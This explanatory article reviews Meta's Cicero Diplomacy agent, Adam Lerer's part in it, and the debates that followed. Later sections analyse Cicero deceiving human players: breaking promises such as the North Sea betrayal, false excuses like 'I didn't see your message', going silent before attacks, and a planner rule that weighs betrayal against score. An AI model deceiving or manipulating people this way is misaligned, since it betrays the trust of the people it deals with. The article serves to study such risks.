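# Adam Lerer's Cicero Work: Its Reception and Legacy in AI Safety Debates

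## What Cicero was and what its authors claimed in 2022

Cicero is an AI agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray one another. Meta, the company behind Facebook, made it public on 22 November 2022. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), presented it as the first AI to reach human-level performance in the game. Programs had already beaten the best humans at chess, Go and poker, but talk has no value in those games. Cicero had to win cooperation in ordinary English from people who did not know they were dealing with a machine. It became a common example in arguments about AI systems that persuade or deceive.

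Adam Lerer, then a researcher at Meta, was one of the Cicero paper's four corresponding authors, with Noam Brown, Emily Dinan and Mike Lewis. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) lists its authors alphabetically, so Lerer's place in the byline doesn't show how much he contributed. Its note on contributions says he helped develop the algorithms, code and experiments and helped write the paper. He had previously worked on Meta's agents for no-press Diplomacy, the version of the game without conversation. His website lists a 2020 paper on such an agent, to which he and Jonathan Gray contributed equally, and a second from 2021. He has since left Meta. A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, gives his employer in October 2023 as Google DeepMind. His record in dblp, a bibliography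 of computer science, includes the safety report that OpenAI issued for its o1 model in December 2024, which suggests he later worked at OpenAI. His website still mentions Meta, and his current job is uncertain.

### Why an agent needs human allies

Each Diplomacy player commands one of seven European powers in 1901. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can stay in place, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit, including another player's. Equal forces block each other, so a player makes little progress without support from others. Players therefore spend the game trading promises of support, which no rule requires them to keep.

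Self-play, the method behind most earlier AI successes in games, is not enough for full-press Diplomacy, the version with free conversation. In chess or two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plays against copies of itself can in principle learn a strategy that no opponent beats on average, without human examples. This guarantee does not hold when players can cooperate. There may then be several stable but incompatible ways of playing, and copies of one agent can settle on a way that no human shares, however much computing power they have. Lerer and his colleagues had encountered this problem in no-press Diplomacy. As Bakhtin and colleagues recount, a self-play algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game did poorly in games with several humans because it had not learned what potential allies expect. In earlier experiments, agents that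 developed language through self-play had produced messages that people could not interpret.

Pure imitation of humans fails for a different reason. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) give an example in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. A model trained to predict human moves put a 94% probability on England shipping an army to Norway. Russia then sent England a message: "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, yet the model now put 85% on Belgium. In the human games on which it had trained, such messages mostly followed real agreements, and the model had learned the correlation without the cause. A player who noticed this could have steered the model by thanking it for agreements it had never made.

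Cicero's designers wanted to combine the strength gained from self-play with the conventions found in human games. Brown and colleagues cite a similar idea in a 2019 method by Lerer and Alex Peysakhovich, which also combined self-play with imitation.

### From plan to message

Cicero combines three separately designed parts: a language model, a planner and a set of filters. The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Meta's researchers took a model already trained on internet text and trained it further on 40,408 games with dialogue from the website webDiplomacy.net, containing about 12.9 million messages. The model learned to predict the next message from the conversation so far, the position on the board, recent orders and the player's rating. In live play, the researchers set the rating to the top fifth so that the model would imitate better players.

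A model trained in this way produces plausible Diplomacy talk, but the talk isn't connected to a plan. The researchers connected the two by conditioning each message on what they called an intent, a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it is addressing. If the intent includes Cicero entering Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model is likely to produce a request for that support.

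To learn this, the model needed millions of past messages labelled with intents, but the old games had no such labels. Players' final moves were a poor substitute, since some players had lied and others had changed their minds after further talk. So the researchers trained a second model on a "truthful" subset of the games to infer the moves that a message implied. To find that subset, they gave every turn a lie score based on the probability a dialogue model assigned to complaints such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the following turn. They discarded the 5% of turns with the highest scores. When they labelled a message, they also hid everything after it and inserted a fictitious exchange in which both players confirmed their orders.

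Brown and colleagues checked the labels against 194 messages they had marked by hand. The basic version of the labelling model recovered the marked orders in 77% of cases and the final version in 97%. Restricting the data to truthful turns added the last four points of that gain. The restriction was meant to improve control, because a plan could steer the words more firmly later if the labels matched the words more closely.

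Expert players rated unfiltered messages for 126 positions. They judged 93% of the full model's messages consistent with the plan for the next moves, compared with 76% for a version that saw only the conversation. They rated 37% of the full model's messages as notably high quality, compared with 21% for the other version. The experts were co-authors of the paper but did not know which model had written each message.

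During a game the intents come from the planner. It starts from an anchor policy, a prediction of what a human would do in the same position after the same conversation, and then looks for better moves without straying too far. The algorithm, piKL, assumes that each player tries to maximise

U = u − λ·KL(π‖τ)

Here π is the player's policy, a list of probabilities over possible sets of orders, and u is the score that the player can expect from it, given what the others are likely to do. The anchor policy is τ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the price of departing. In words, a player's utility is the expected score minus a penalty for behaving unlike a human. The algorithm improves its predictions over repeated rounds, in each of which it weights a set of orders by

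τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the average value of the orders a in the rounds so far.

Suppose humans choose two sets of orders equally often, and one is worth two percentage points more of the final score. With λ at 0.01, the formula makes the better set about seven times as likely as the other. With λ at 0.3, the better set is only 7% more likely, so the prediction stays close to human habit. Cicero's planner used six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3 so that its predictions covered players who stick closely to convention and to their word as well as players who seek an advantage.

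The same calculation protects Cicero against other players' lies, as it has no lie detector during play. Its prediction for a player depends on both what the conversation makes likely and whether a different move would benefit that player more. Because conversations are private, the planner makes a separate prediction for each opponent, using only the messages Cicero has exchanged with that opponent. The estimates of how good a position is come from self-play without dialogue, with the same kind of penalty for play unlike a human's. Cicero then chooses its orders in response to all six predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit what it has said.

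For the other half of the intent, the planner considers only moves that are likely according to both its own prediction for the recipient and a model of what humans propose in such conversations. From these it selects the one with the highest expected score for Cicero, though the suggestion may well help the recipient too.

The language model writes several candidate messages, which then pass through filters:

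- Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense. The researchers had trained them to tell human messages from deliberately corrupted ones. In live games they rejected 53% of candidates.
- A consistency check removes messages that would make Cicero's intended move look less likely. In a validation set of 1,013 messages it caught 65% of those that contradicted their intent, but only 20 messages in the set did so, which makes the figure a rough one.
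- The value-based filter estimates how each message would change the recipient's behaviour, and what the change would do to Cicero's expected score. It compares eight candidates, and where they differ enough in value, in roughly 15% of cases, it discards the worst three.
- Word lists and simple rules block abuse, repetition and talk of things outside the game.

### What honesty meant in the design

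Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had reached human-level play by steering Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The technical basis for this claim is that Cicero conditioned every message about the current turn on the move it intended to play when it wrote the message. The team could have let the planner choose a false intent whenever lying would help Cicero, but did not. They described this choice as the one that maximises both honesty and the ability to coordinate.

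Three features of the design limit what the phrase covers. First, Cicero recomputed its plans every time it sent or received a message and played the latest one at the end of the turn, so an accurate statement could be out of date a minute later. Second, Cicero did not plan the moves for future turns. A model that imitated human players filled in that part of the intent, so what Cicero said about next year rested on what a human might have said. Third, the value-based filter could block a true message that would lose Cicero points, such as a warning to the player it was about to attack. Lerer and his coauthors added the filter because conditioning messages on Cicero's real plans leaked information. They also noted that hostile intents were unfamiliar inputs for the language model, since humans rarely announce their attacks.

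To keep up with the clock in the fast games, the team ran a separate machine for each of the six conversations and another to update Cicero's orders. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that messages to one player could lag slightly behind what the others had just said.

A message therefore counted as honest if it matched Cicero's plan when it was sent. The paper supports its claim of honesty with Cicero's design and expert ratings, but does not report how often Cicero's final moves matched its promises. Lerer appears to have shared the favourable view. According to a video caption on Meta AI's project page, "Andrew and Adam", evidently the Diplomacy expert Andrew Goff and Lerer, attributed Cicero's strength to its use of honesty.

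### Forty games in a blitz league

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, the team entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league on webDiplomacy.net. These were blitz games, which allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn and ended after the game year 1908. If nobody had won by then, each player scored in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres they held. Cicero sent 5,277 messages and played against 82 people.

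Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, slightly over twice its opponents' mean of 12.4%. Seven players share each game's points, so an equal share is 14.3%, and Cicero averaged about 1.8 times that. The ratio to its opponents' score is higher because every point Cicero gained was one they lost.

The authors also reported that Cicero finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. In the supplement's full table, it ranked tenth of 83 overall. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, so a single lucky result could have put them there. Cicero came fourth among the 46 participants with at least two games and second among the 19 with at least five, behind a player who averaged 35% over 11 games. These results show strong play for a fast online league, but they don't show that Cicero could beat the best human players, and the authors claimed only human-level performance.

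To measure how much dialogue contributed to the result, Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero played with those it would have given before any conversation that turn. Dialogue helped Cicero coordinate with other players, though it still coordinated less than the humans in the same games. With dialogue, an average of 2.6 supports per game between Cicero and another player matched the move the supported unit actually made, compared with 2.1 without dialogue and 3.5 for the humans.

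Simulations give less support to the intents in particular. Against six agents that imitated human play, Cicero's average score was 32.0%, or 13.7% when the researchers stopped it from sending messages. But removing the intents and all the filters raised the score from 32.0% to 35.5%. The imitation agents responded to the number of friendly messages, and Cicero sent more of them without filters. The researchers reasonably concluded that such opponents are a poor test of dialogue, which leaves the expert ratings as the main evidence that intents improved what Cicero said.

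Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged several other weaknesses. Cicero sometimes misdescribed the board or contradicted its own plans. In one test game, playing Austria, it asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move. They thought these mistakes probably raised little suspicion because humans make similar ones and five-minute turns leave no time to dwell on them, and they expected longer negotiations to be harder. Intents also gave Cicero little control over when to ask a question, reveal information strategically or explain its reasons. In the supplement, they also warned that similar technology could be used to manipulate people.

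Cicero's most consequential limit was that it considered only how dialogue would affect the current turn's moves, with no model of how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. But Meta AI's announcement, released with the code, said Cicero could deduce that it would need a certain player's support later in the game and craft a strategy to win that player's favour. The planner described in the paper has no mechanism for this. Cicero's messages could still sound like those of a patient ally because it was trained on messages from people who were thinking several turns ahead.

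## First reactions: praise, the argument over its design, and alarm

Meta AI (2022) called Cicero a breakthrough toward AI that has mastered negotiation, persuasion and working with people, and said that players often favoured working with Cicero over working with other humans. The paper's supplement offers little evidence for that preference, since Cicero coordinated fewer support moves per game than the human players did. In a shorter post for the public, Meta AI wrote of "a new era" for AI that collaborates with people in games, but conceded that Cicero could play only Diplomacy. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, called such an agent "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI" on the project's website, *AI at Meta presents Cicero*.

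Researchers outside Meta were nearly as warm. Yoram Bachrach, a DeepMind computer scientist who had worked on Diplomacy, called the results "spectacular" in a Science news story, *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), carried on the site of the University of Southern California's ICT. As recently as February 2021, he had spoken of "early days" for work on the full game, according to *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* (2022), a summary posted on the forum LessWrong on the day of the announcement. *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), a blog post on language technology, called the work "fabulous". Noam Brown told Science that when he began the project in 2019, he had expected it to take a decade.

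Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiating agents at the University of Southern California, was also impressed by the work but questioned how much the dialogue had contributed. Diplomacy experts had rated about 10% of Cicero's messages as inconsistent with its plan or with the state of the game. "That suggests it's saying a lot of crap," he told Science.

### What the headlines added

Journalists disagreed about how honest Cicero was. Popular Science ran the headline *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, while Vice ran *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. According to Vice, lying helps casual players, but strong players gain more from alliances that let them plan further ahead, so Cicero's designers made it totally honest. The designers had claimed only that it was largely honest. Science's reporter wrote that the agent had learned on its own to balance deception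 and honesty, although the team had deliberately tied its messages to its real plans.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh also overstated the top-10% result. In The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, he wrote that around 10% of the humans Cicero played against had beaten it. The ranking doesn't show this, since it compares average scores and leaves out everyone who played only once. But Walsh was right that Cicero was far from superhuman. He expected Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive and a former world team champion at Diplomacy, to beat it easily.

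Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has played a good deal of online Diplomacy, argued in *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022) that Cicero had grasped the basics of the game in a format that suited it, but had not "solved" Diplomacy. Online players value allies who write to them at length, and a human with five minutes per turn can't do that for six people at once. Humans also tend to go quiet towards a player they are about to attack, which gives the attack away. Cicero mostly avoided this. Because nobody knew which player was the machine, opponents assumed it might take revenge for a betrayal, though it rarely used resources to punish anyone. Mowshowitz did not expect it to do well at a world championship with full-length turns.

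Mowshowitz drew his evidence largely from a video in which one human knowingly faced six copies of Cicero. One of the paper's authors, answering similar criticism on LessWrong, wrote that the team had designed Cicero for anonymous games with a large pool of players, and that it would play less predictably if its planner assumed everyone knew it was a bot. Mowshowitz also called Cicero's tactics mediocre, but qualified this after an author told him that the same engine had won a no-press tournament.

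The team chose the blitz format for a practical reason. In a Reddit Q&A on 8 December 2022, Emily Dinan explained through the team's account, MetaAI_Official, that they had first aimed for games with 24-hour turns but couldn't collect enough of them, because a single game can take months. She accepted that slower games would be harder, because messages are longer and opponents have time to probe a mistake. The choice of blitz therefore needn't have been an attempt to make the agent look better, but it left most of how people play Diplomacy untested.

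### Marcus and Davis on a hand-built machine

Three days after the announcement, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, published an essay on Cicero in Marcus's newsletter. Communications of the ACM republished the essay. They called the results "genuinely impressive" and judged that no earlier AI system had integrated language and action so deeply. They were most interested in how Meta's team had done it.

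They thought much of Cicero's success came from structure that people had designed before training began. They contrasted it with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess, and with GPT-3, the OpenAI language model, which simply works on sequences of words. Cicero's designers had divided the work among specialised modules and had to combine game theory, which deals with actions but not language, with techniques developed for purely linguistic tasks such as translation.

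The training data took similar labour. Marcus and Davis counted four kinds:

- records of about 125,300 human games;
- the general text behind the language model;
- thousands of expert judgments on messages from an early version of Cicero;
- synthetic data sets, many of them made by hand, to correct particular faults such as miscounting units or misreading negation.

The supplement contains another example of this manual work. Bakhtin and colleagues had Diplomacy experts write good opening messages, and the software inserted two of these into the conversation history before Cicero wrote its own first message of a game. In a blind comparison, participants preferred the messages written with this help in 73% of 121 pairs.

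Marcus and Davis described parts of Cicero as neurosymbolic, meaning that they combined neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The system linked English sentences to formal game orders, so a question about support in Belgium matched a particular line of notation. Its designers had also built in the structure of a dialogue and the idea that lying changes what a message reveals about a player's moves. Marcus and Davis thought this looked more like the hand-coded AI of earlier decades than a typical deep learning system. But they did not think Cicero reasoned as people do. A human player presumably thinks about what the others want and how they would react to a threat, while Cicero played without representing such thoughts directly.

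They took Cicero as evidence against the view that ever larger models will be enough, and against end-to-end learning, in which one general algorithm does everything with little built-in structure. They thought machine learning might prove more valuable inside highly structured systems.

Marcus and Davis were much less sure that this particular structure would be useful elsewhere. A human could probably cope with a map of Europe in 1400 or a rule that added air forces, but their best guess was that Cicero would need retraining almost from scratch. AlphaZero could move to a larger Go board with little new human labour because it learns from games against itself, whereas Cicero's developers would have to wait for people to play another 125,000 games or so. Marcus and Davis thought the general style of work might carry over to bidding in bridge or planning a wedding, but perhaps not many of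 the specifics. This doubt weakens their larger argument somewhat, since the manual design work they admired also limited Cicero to one board.

### Scale or structure

A dispute on the same question had begun on LessWrong before the essay appeared. The pseudonymous writer Gwern defended the scaling hypothesis, the view that AI abilities come mainly from larger networks, more data and more computing power. In June 2020 Gwern had predicted that Diplomacy agents using natural language could not be much harder to build than the no-press agents of the time. The researchers and forecasters who expected a ten-year wait had been wrong. Gwern also pointed out that Cicero used a language model that would have been among the largest in the world three years earlier, trained on up to 256 graphics processors, and that its planner needed 80 processor cores and eight graphics processors during play.

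Gwern doubted that the special modules were critical, because the filters removed only 15.5% of messages. That figure understates their role, since the classifiers for nonsense alone rejected more than half of the candidate messages in live games. Gwern's more general objection was that the case for hybrid systems can be made to fit any result and so predicts nothing. Gwern argued that engineers can always improve a large model by attaching hand-made parts. Supporters of hybrids then credit those parts, until a larger and often simpler model overtakes the hybrid a few years later.

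An AI safety researcher with a background in industry replied that the scaling theory had the same weakness. Either theory could explain Cicero after the fact, since its makers had both combined separate components cleverly and used a great deal of computing power. The researcher preferred hybrids for safety reasons, because engineers can more easily inspect and test a system made of separate parts with legible connections between them. Gwern answered that larger networks were becoming easier to interpret, and that a system too weak to solve the problem offers no meaningful safety.

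Another commenter, LawrenceC, agreed that Cicero was complicated and specialised, but expected that within a year or two someone would use a more general model and do without "all these dongles". Mowshowitz sided with Marcus on how to interpret the result, because he thought how the team had built Cicero mattered more than who had predicted its date.

Adam Lerer's own forecast drew on both positions. Posting through MetaAI_Official in the Reddit session and signing as AL, he recalled suggesting at the start of the Diplomacy work that the next challenge would be an agent that could read the rules of any game and play it at an intermediate level. He wrote that language models had progressed so much that such a system might be possible within two to three years, given substantial effort. He added that nobody yet knew how to turn a text description into the symbolic representation required for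 planning. Lerer thus expected language models to supply the generality but still assumed that a planner would work alongside them.

Cicero alone could not settle the argument, because Meta's team had increased scale and added structure at once. To separate their effects, researchers could put language models of different sizes into Cicero's architecture, or remove parts of the architecture while keeping the same model, and test each version against people. The team ran no such games. Dinan explained that an agent with no dialogue, or with a language model not conditioned on intents, would probably have frustrated its opponents and given itself away. The expert ratings show that intents improved the messages, which supports the case for structure, but they don't show how many more games Cicero won as a result.

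Later work makes Cicero's language abilities look less important. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), by Wongkamjan and colleagues, reports that limiting Cicero's ability to communicate did not impair its play. This supports Gratch's doubt about the dialogue. It gives little support to either side of the argument about scale, because the remaining planner is carefully designed and also needs a lot of computing power.

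A new map or changed rules would be a better test. If a general model could read the new rules and negotiate well without retraining, the case for building in knowledge of the game would weaken. If it played well only after engineers attached a planner, Marcus and Davis would have the stronger argument. General language models have since played the full game without special training, so specialized components are not necessary to play it. Results against human opponents under comparable conditions would help show whether they are necessary to play it well.

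### The alarm about persuasion

Other readers were more concerned with why anyone had built Cicero than with how it worked. Days before the announcement reached LessWrong's readers, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had asked people on Twitter to agree not to train AI to superhuman levels at full-press Diplomacy. Erich Grunewald collected several reactions in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* (2022), including a sarcastic post by Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies technology, about an AI learning to plan world conquest, negotiate with humans in English "and then betray them".

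The jokes reflected a worry about agents that use conversation to move people towards a goal those people can't see. Cicero has simple versions of the parts such an agent would need. Its planner and value-based filter steer its messages towards a higher score, while the recipient sees only a friendly suggestion. This is fair in Diplomacy because all seven players know that the others want supply centres. If the score were money or votes, the recipient might not realise there was a contest.

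In their supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues had already raised the risk of manipulation, citing earlier warnings that a conversational agent could learn to nudge people towards an objective. They wrote that any manipulation by Cicero was limited to plans in a board game, but that the same method of control might be used to teach someone a new skill or to defraud them of money. They called for more research on safeguards before anyone deployed such technology, and mentioned tools for detecting machine-written text and rules that require bots to identify themselves in commerce and politics. Science's reporter also listed political manipulation and the extraction of sensitive information as risks. Walsh, who thought the technology "could be easily misused", reminded readers of Facebook's earlier experiment in manipulating its users' emotions.

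Cicero did not identify itself to its opponents, and the researchers did not tell them that a machine had joined their game. The webDiplomacy site does tell users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI agents. The researchers explained in the supplement that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and that they expected players who knew about the agent to treat it differently. During an earlier no-press experiment, some players had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it. After the Cicero games, the researchers informed all participants, offered them a way to contact the team, and asked for consent to publish their conversations.

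These are sound reasons for an experiment, but they mean that Cicero's results measure its influence over people who mostly thought it was human, which is close to the situation its critics feared. Gratch told Science that manipulation is not necessarily bad, as long as people know that they are dealing with an AI and that it will not lie to them. Cicero's opponents learned only afterwards that they had been playing against an AI.

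Meta's wording also irritated some readers. The company described Diplomacy as a game of building trust, negotiating and cooperating, and Gwern remarked that it had left out some relevant verbs. A reader of Mowshowitz's post called Cicero the most depressing AI news they could remember. This reader was not surprised by the algorithms but objected to Meta's pride in a system that used cooperative talk to form alliances to exterminate enemies. Another reader was encouraged that cooperation seemed advantageous even in such a destructive game.

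There is a reasonable case for calling Cicero cooperative. Researchers in cooperative AI study agents whose interests partly conflict, and the supplement quotes a group of them who had proposed Diplomacy as an example for that reason. But Cicero cooperated mainly to raise its own score. The word describes some of its behaviour but doesn't imply that its partners benefit in the end.

Gwern suspected that even if every message was honest when Cicero sent it, the system as a whole might come to favour honest statements that made a useful betrayal possible later. On this view, making one part of a system honest doesn't guarantee that the whole system is. Gwern was unsure whether this had happened in Cicero. Grunewald noted that the dialogue model had not been part of the self-play training, but thought the planner could still have learned to do this. He also quoted Lerer, who wrote that the team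 had abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt later cooperation. That explanation is less reassuring than a principled refusal to deceive, since a planner that judged this better might find lies that helped it.

Many safety-minded readers still thought the alarm was excessive. LawrenceC saw no new techniques in the paper and little reason to revise estimates of AI capabilities or of Meta's plans, since the company had worked on Diplomacy publicly for over a year. Another commenter pointed out that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had not expected expert-level play until 2025. Someone replied that Kokotajlo had imagined a system built around a giant general model, whereas Meta had combined small, specialised ones. One of Mowshowitz's readers compared Cicero's betrayals to a computer opponent breaking a peace treaty in the strategy game Civilization,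 and thought they were too remote from real life to count as deception.

Grunewald reached a similar view with low confidence. He argued that Cicero applied known methods to a new game and did not markedly advance either strategy or persuasion. Its copies did not talk to each other during self-play, because generating the messages would have taken too much computing power. Cicero had therefore never practised persuasion by trial and error, which would have been more worrying. His argument is a better response to fears of a sudden leap in ability than to fears of misuse, since known methods may be enough for misuse.

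Gwern placed Cicero among the worse things a researcher could work on, with few realistic benefits, though far from the most harmful research. Mowshowitz thought people should now regard Meta as "even more of a bad actor", but on balance the news barely changed his views about AI. Grunewald already considered Meta careless about catastrophic risk and did not think Cicero made the case any stronger. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought that people who already followed AI safety had little to learn from Cicero, but that it was proving good at convincing everyone else that AI was frightening.

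## Did Cicero lie, and could it persuade?

When Meta released Cicero, Mike Lewis, one of the paper's corresponding authors, wrote on Twitter that the team had designed it to "never intentionally backstab". He said its messages matched the moves it planned at the time, though it sometimes changed its plans later. The headline of Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* turned this into a claim that Cicero never "intentionally" lies. A year later, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the transcripts of Cicero's games and called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that mislead people.

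### The cases in the transcripts

Park and colleagues define deception as any regular pattern of behaviour that creates false beliefs in others and serves some goal other than telling the truth. A system doesn't need beliefs or desires to meet this definition; it is enough that people would call the same pattern deceptive in a human. The survey's two conditions for promises are that the speaker means the promise when making it and then keeps it.

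Park and colleagues' main example of a promise that Cicero never meant to keep comes from a game in which it played France. Cicero arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call the deception premeditated because Cicero plotted with Germany before making the promise to England, so they think a change of mind can't explain it. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

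In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. The human playing Russia asked why, and Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to betray it first. In the last case, Cicero's infrastructure failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The girlfriend message was plainly false, but it is weak evidence that Cicero lied strategically. The language model made up details about its personal life because players in the training games often discussed theirs. Bakhtin and colleagues knew this and blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce it, but this message got past the list. Cicero's planner handled only moves, so it could not have invented a girlfriend to gain an advantage.

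The answer to Russia is also poor evidence of what the planner had calculated. An intent lists moves without giving reasons, so the language model had to supply them. In late 2022 a forum writer noticed a milder example of this in a recorded game. Cicero, playing Turkey, told its ally that it was moving a fleet into the Black Sea to support the ally's move into Rumania, although it was already supporting that move from Bulgaria. The fleet move was real, but the reason Cicero gave for it was probably false. The writer concluded that Cicero was honest only in the sense that it tried to report its current plan.

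The broken agreements are more serious, but the survey doesn't show how common they were. Park and colleagues report "numerous examples" without counting the promises Cicero kept, and a claim about a systematic pattern needs a comparison like that.

When the journal Patterns published the survey in May 2024, Meta told the news agency AFP that Cicero was purely a research project. The company said it had trained the models only to play Diplomacy and had no plans to use the work in its products. In its statement, Meta did not respond to the charge that Cicero had lied.

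### What a promise was worth to the planner

The supplement to the Cicero paper gives the rule that selected Cicero's final orders, which shows how firmly a promise bound it. Cicero played the set of orders, a, with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · log τ(a)

As in piKL, u is the expected score and τ is the anchor policy, here the estimated probability that a human would play those orders after the same conversation. An outright win earns the maximum score of 1, and the average player scores about 0.143. A promise usually raises τ for the promised move, because people tend to do what they have just said they will. The team set λ, the weight on the τ term, at 0.003.

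The numbers in this example are invented:

| Orders | u | τ | 0.003 × log τ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.002 | 0.298 |
| Betray the ally | 0.32 | 0.01 | −0.014 | 0.306 |

Cicero would choose betrayal here, because with these probabilities it would break its word for any gain above 0.003 × log(0.6/0.01), or about 0.012. That is 1.2% of the points in a game, roughly a twelfth of an average player's share. The threshold rises slowly as the betrayal becomes less like human play. If a human would betray once in 10,000 such situations instead of once in 100, the threshold is still only about 0.026.

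The planner's options also included betrayals. It compared up to 35 sets of orders, drawn from a pool half of which came from a model that had not seen the conversation. One forum commenter predicted that looking inside Cicero would show it calculating the value of backstabs and honest moves side by side. The planner's rule does compare moves this way, although it has no separate category for backstabs.

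The calculation leaves out the harm of losing someone's trust. The model that estimated u took the board and recent orders as input, but no dialogue. It could learn that a player under attack tends to fight back, but not that a player who has been lied to stops believing what Cicero tells them. Lerer had given a similar weakness as one reason for abandoning deliberate deception. The design still allowed Cicero to break promises, and the weakness also affected its decisions about whether to do so.

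Lewis's statement therefore accurately describes the design, but "changes its mind" makes the event sound rarer and more significant than it had to be. Cicero recalculated after every message, and a small shift in expected score could reverse a commitment.

### Two readings of the North Sea promise

It is harder to decide whether this explains the promise to England. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later LessWrong post, goes through the exchange message by message. Cicero first asked Germany which of them should advance on the North Sea, then promised England support, and finally told Germany to move and indicated that England was relying on that support. Cicero's plan could technically have changed between messages, so that each was accurate when sent. The post dismisses this reading as hair-splitting and argues that what matters is whether Cicero's words and moves together look strategically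 deceptive and leave another player worse off.

Cicero's design suggests other explanations too. Separate machines handled the conversations with Germany and England, so the message to England may have been based on a plan that did not yet reflect the latest talk with Germany. Or the language model may have departed from its intent, as experts judged it to do in about 7% of test messages. The value-based filter could then have made a useful mistake more likely to be sent, because it discarded the messages that looked worst for Cicero. Under each explanation, Cicero would have misled England without planning to, so the transcript is better evidence of deception in effect than of premeditation.

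The LessWrong post also objects to the survey's second condition, that an honest promise must always be kept. Suppose two people agree to rent a flat together, and one then gets a dream job in another town. Withdrawing is not a lie, particularly if the person gives notice at once. But someone who has already signed for a different flat and lets the other go on believing in the plan is deceiving them. By this standard, Cicero's main fault was that, according to the post, it never warned anyone when its plans changed.

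### Silence and a false excuse

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player and a co-author of the Cicero paper, has described how Cicero deceived players without breaking a promise. When it planned to attack a player, or to do something that would annoy them, it stopped writing to that player. It also sometimes went quiet after an ally had rejected its plan and proposed one that was worse for Cicero. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, quotes his description.

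If Cicero was still trying to work with the player afterwards, it quite often opened the next round with an apology such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and said it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra recalls that this worked surprisingly well, provided Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same person. Players often forgave the move as an understandable mistake, so Cicero kept both its gain and its ally.

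Zijlstra says Cicero went silent because it generated only honest messages about its plan and a filter then rejected all of them as strategically harmful. This doesn't quite match the supplement, where the value-based filter removes only the worst three of eight candidates. The other filters may have rejected the rest. Cicero's rules for starting conversations may also have contributed. After the first two game years, one rule prompted it to write to a player if its initial plan involved helping that player or attacking a common enemy, but no equivalent rule covered a player it was about to attack. Cicero also didn't always go silent. Zvi Mowshowitz had praised it for mostly avoiding the human habit of going quiet before an attack.

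The excuse is easier to classify than the girlfriend message. Cicero had received the message, so the apology was false, and it led people to trust Cicero more than they should have. The team had tied Cicero's words to its planned moves, but the excuse was about the past, which an intent did not cover. Because the behaviour recurred and helped Cicero, it also fits Park and colleagues' definition better.

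It still doesn't show that Cicero had worked out how to deceive. Dharna and colleagues present the behaviour as something that a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) had learned to exploit. But Cicero's self-play contained no dialogue. Zijlstra more plausibly guesses that people in the training games often apologised this way after a silence, and that the language model copied them.

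### Counting broken promises

Wongkamjan and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games in which two to four humans played against copies of Cicero, which filled the remaining seats. The humans knew that machines were taking part. The players exchanged 27,665 messages, nearly half of them between copies of Cicero. The humans marked the messages they sent or received as truthful or as lies, and they entered their intended moves before each round of negotiation.

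To compare what players said with the moves they made, the researchers trained a parser, a program that converts sentences into a formal representation of their meaning. They counted a commitment as broken when a player agreed to a move but did not include it in their final orders. They counted persuasion as successful when the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their initial plan.

| Measure | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans |
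|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Successful attempts at persuasion | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. The result still shows strong play, and the gap between Cicero and humans was wide for some powers. As Austria, for example, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, while humans averaged 1.0.

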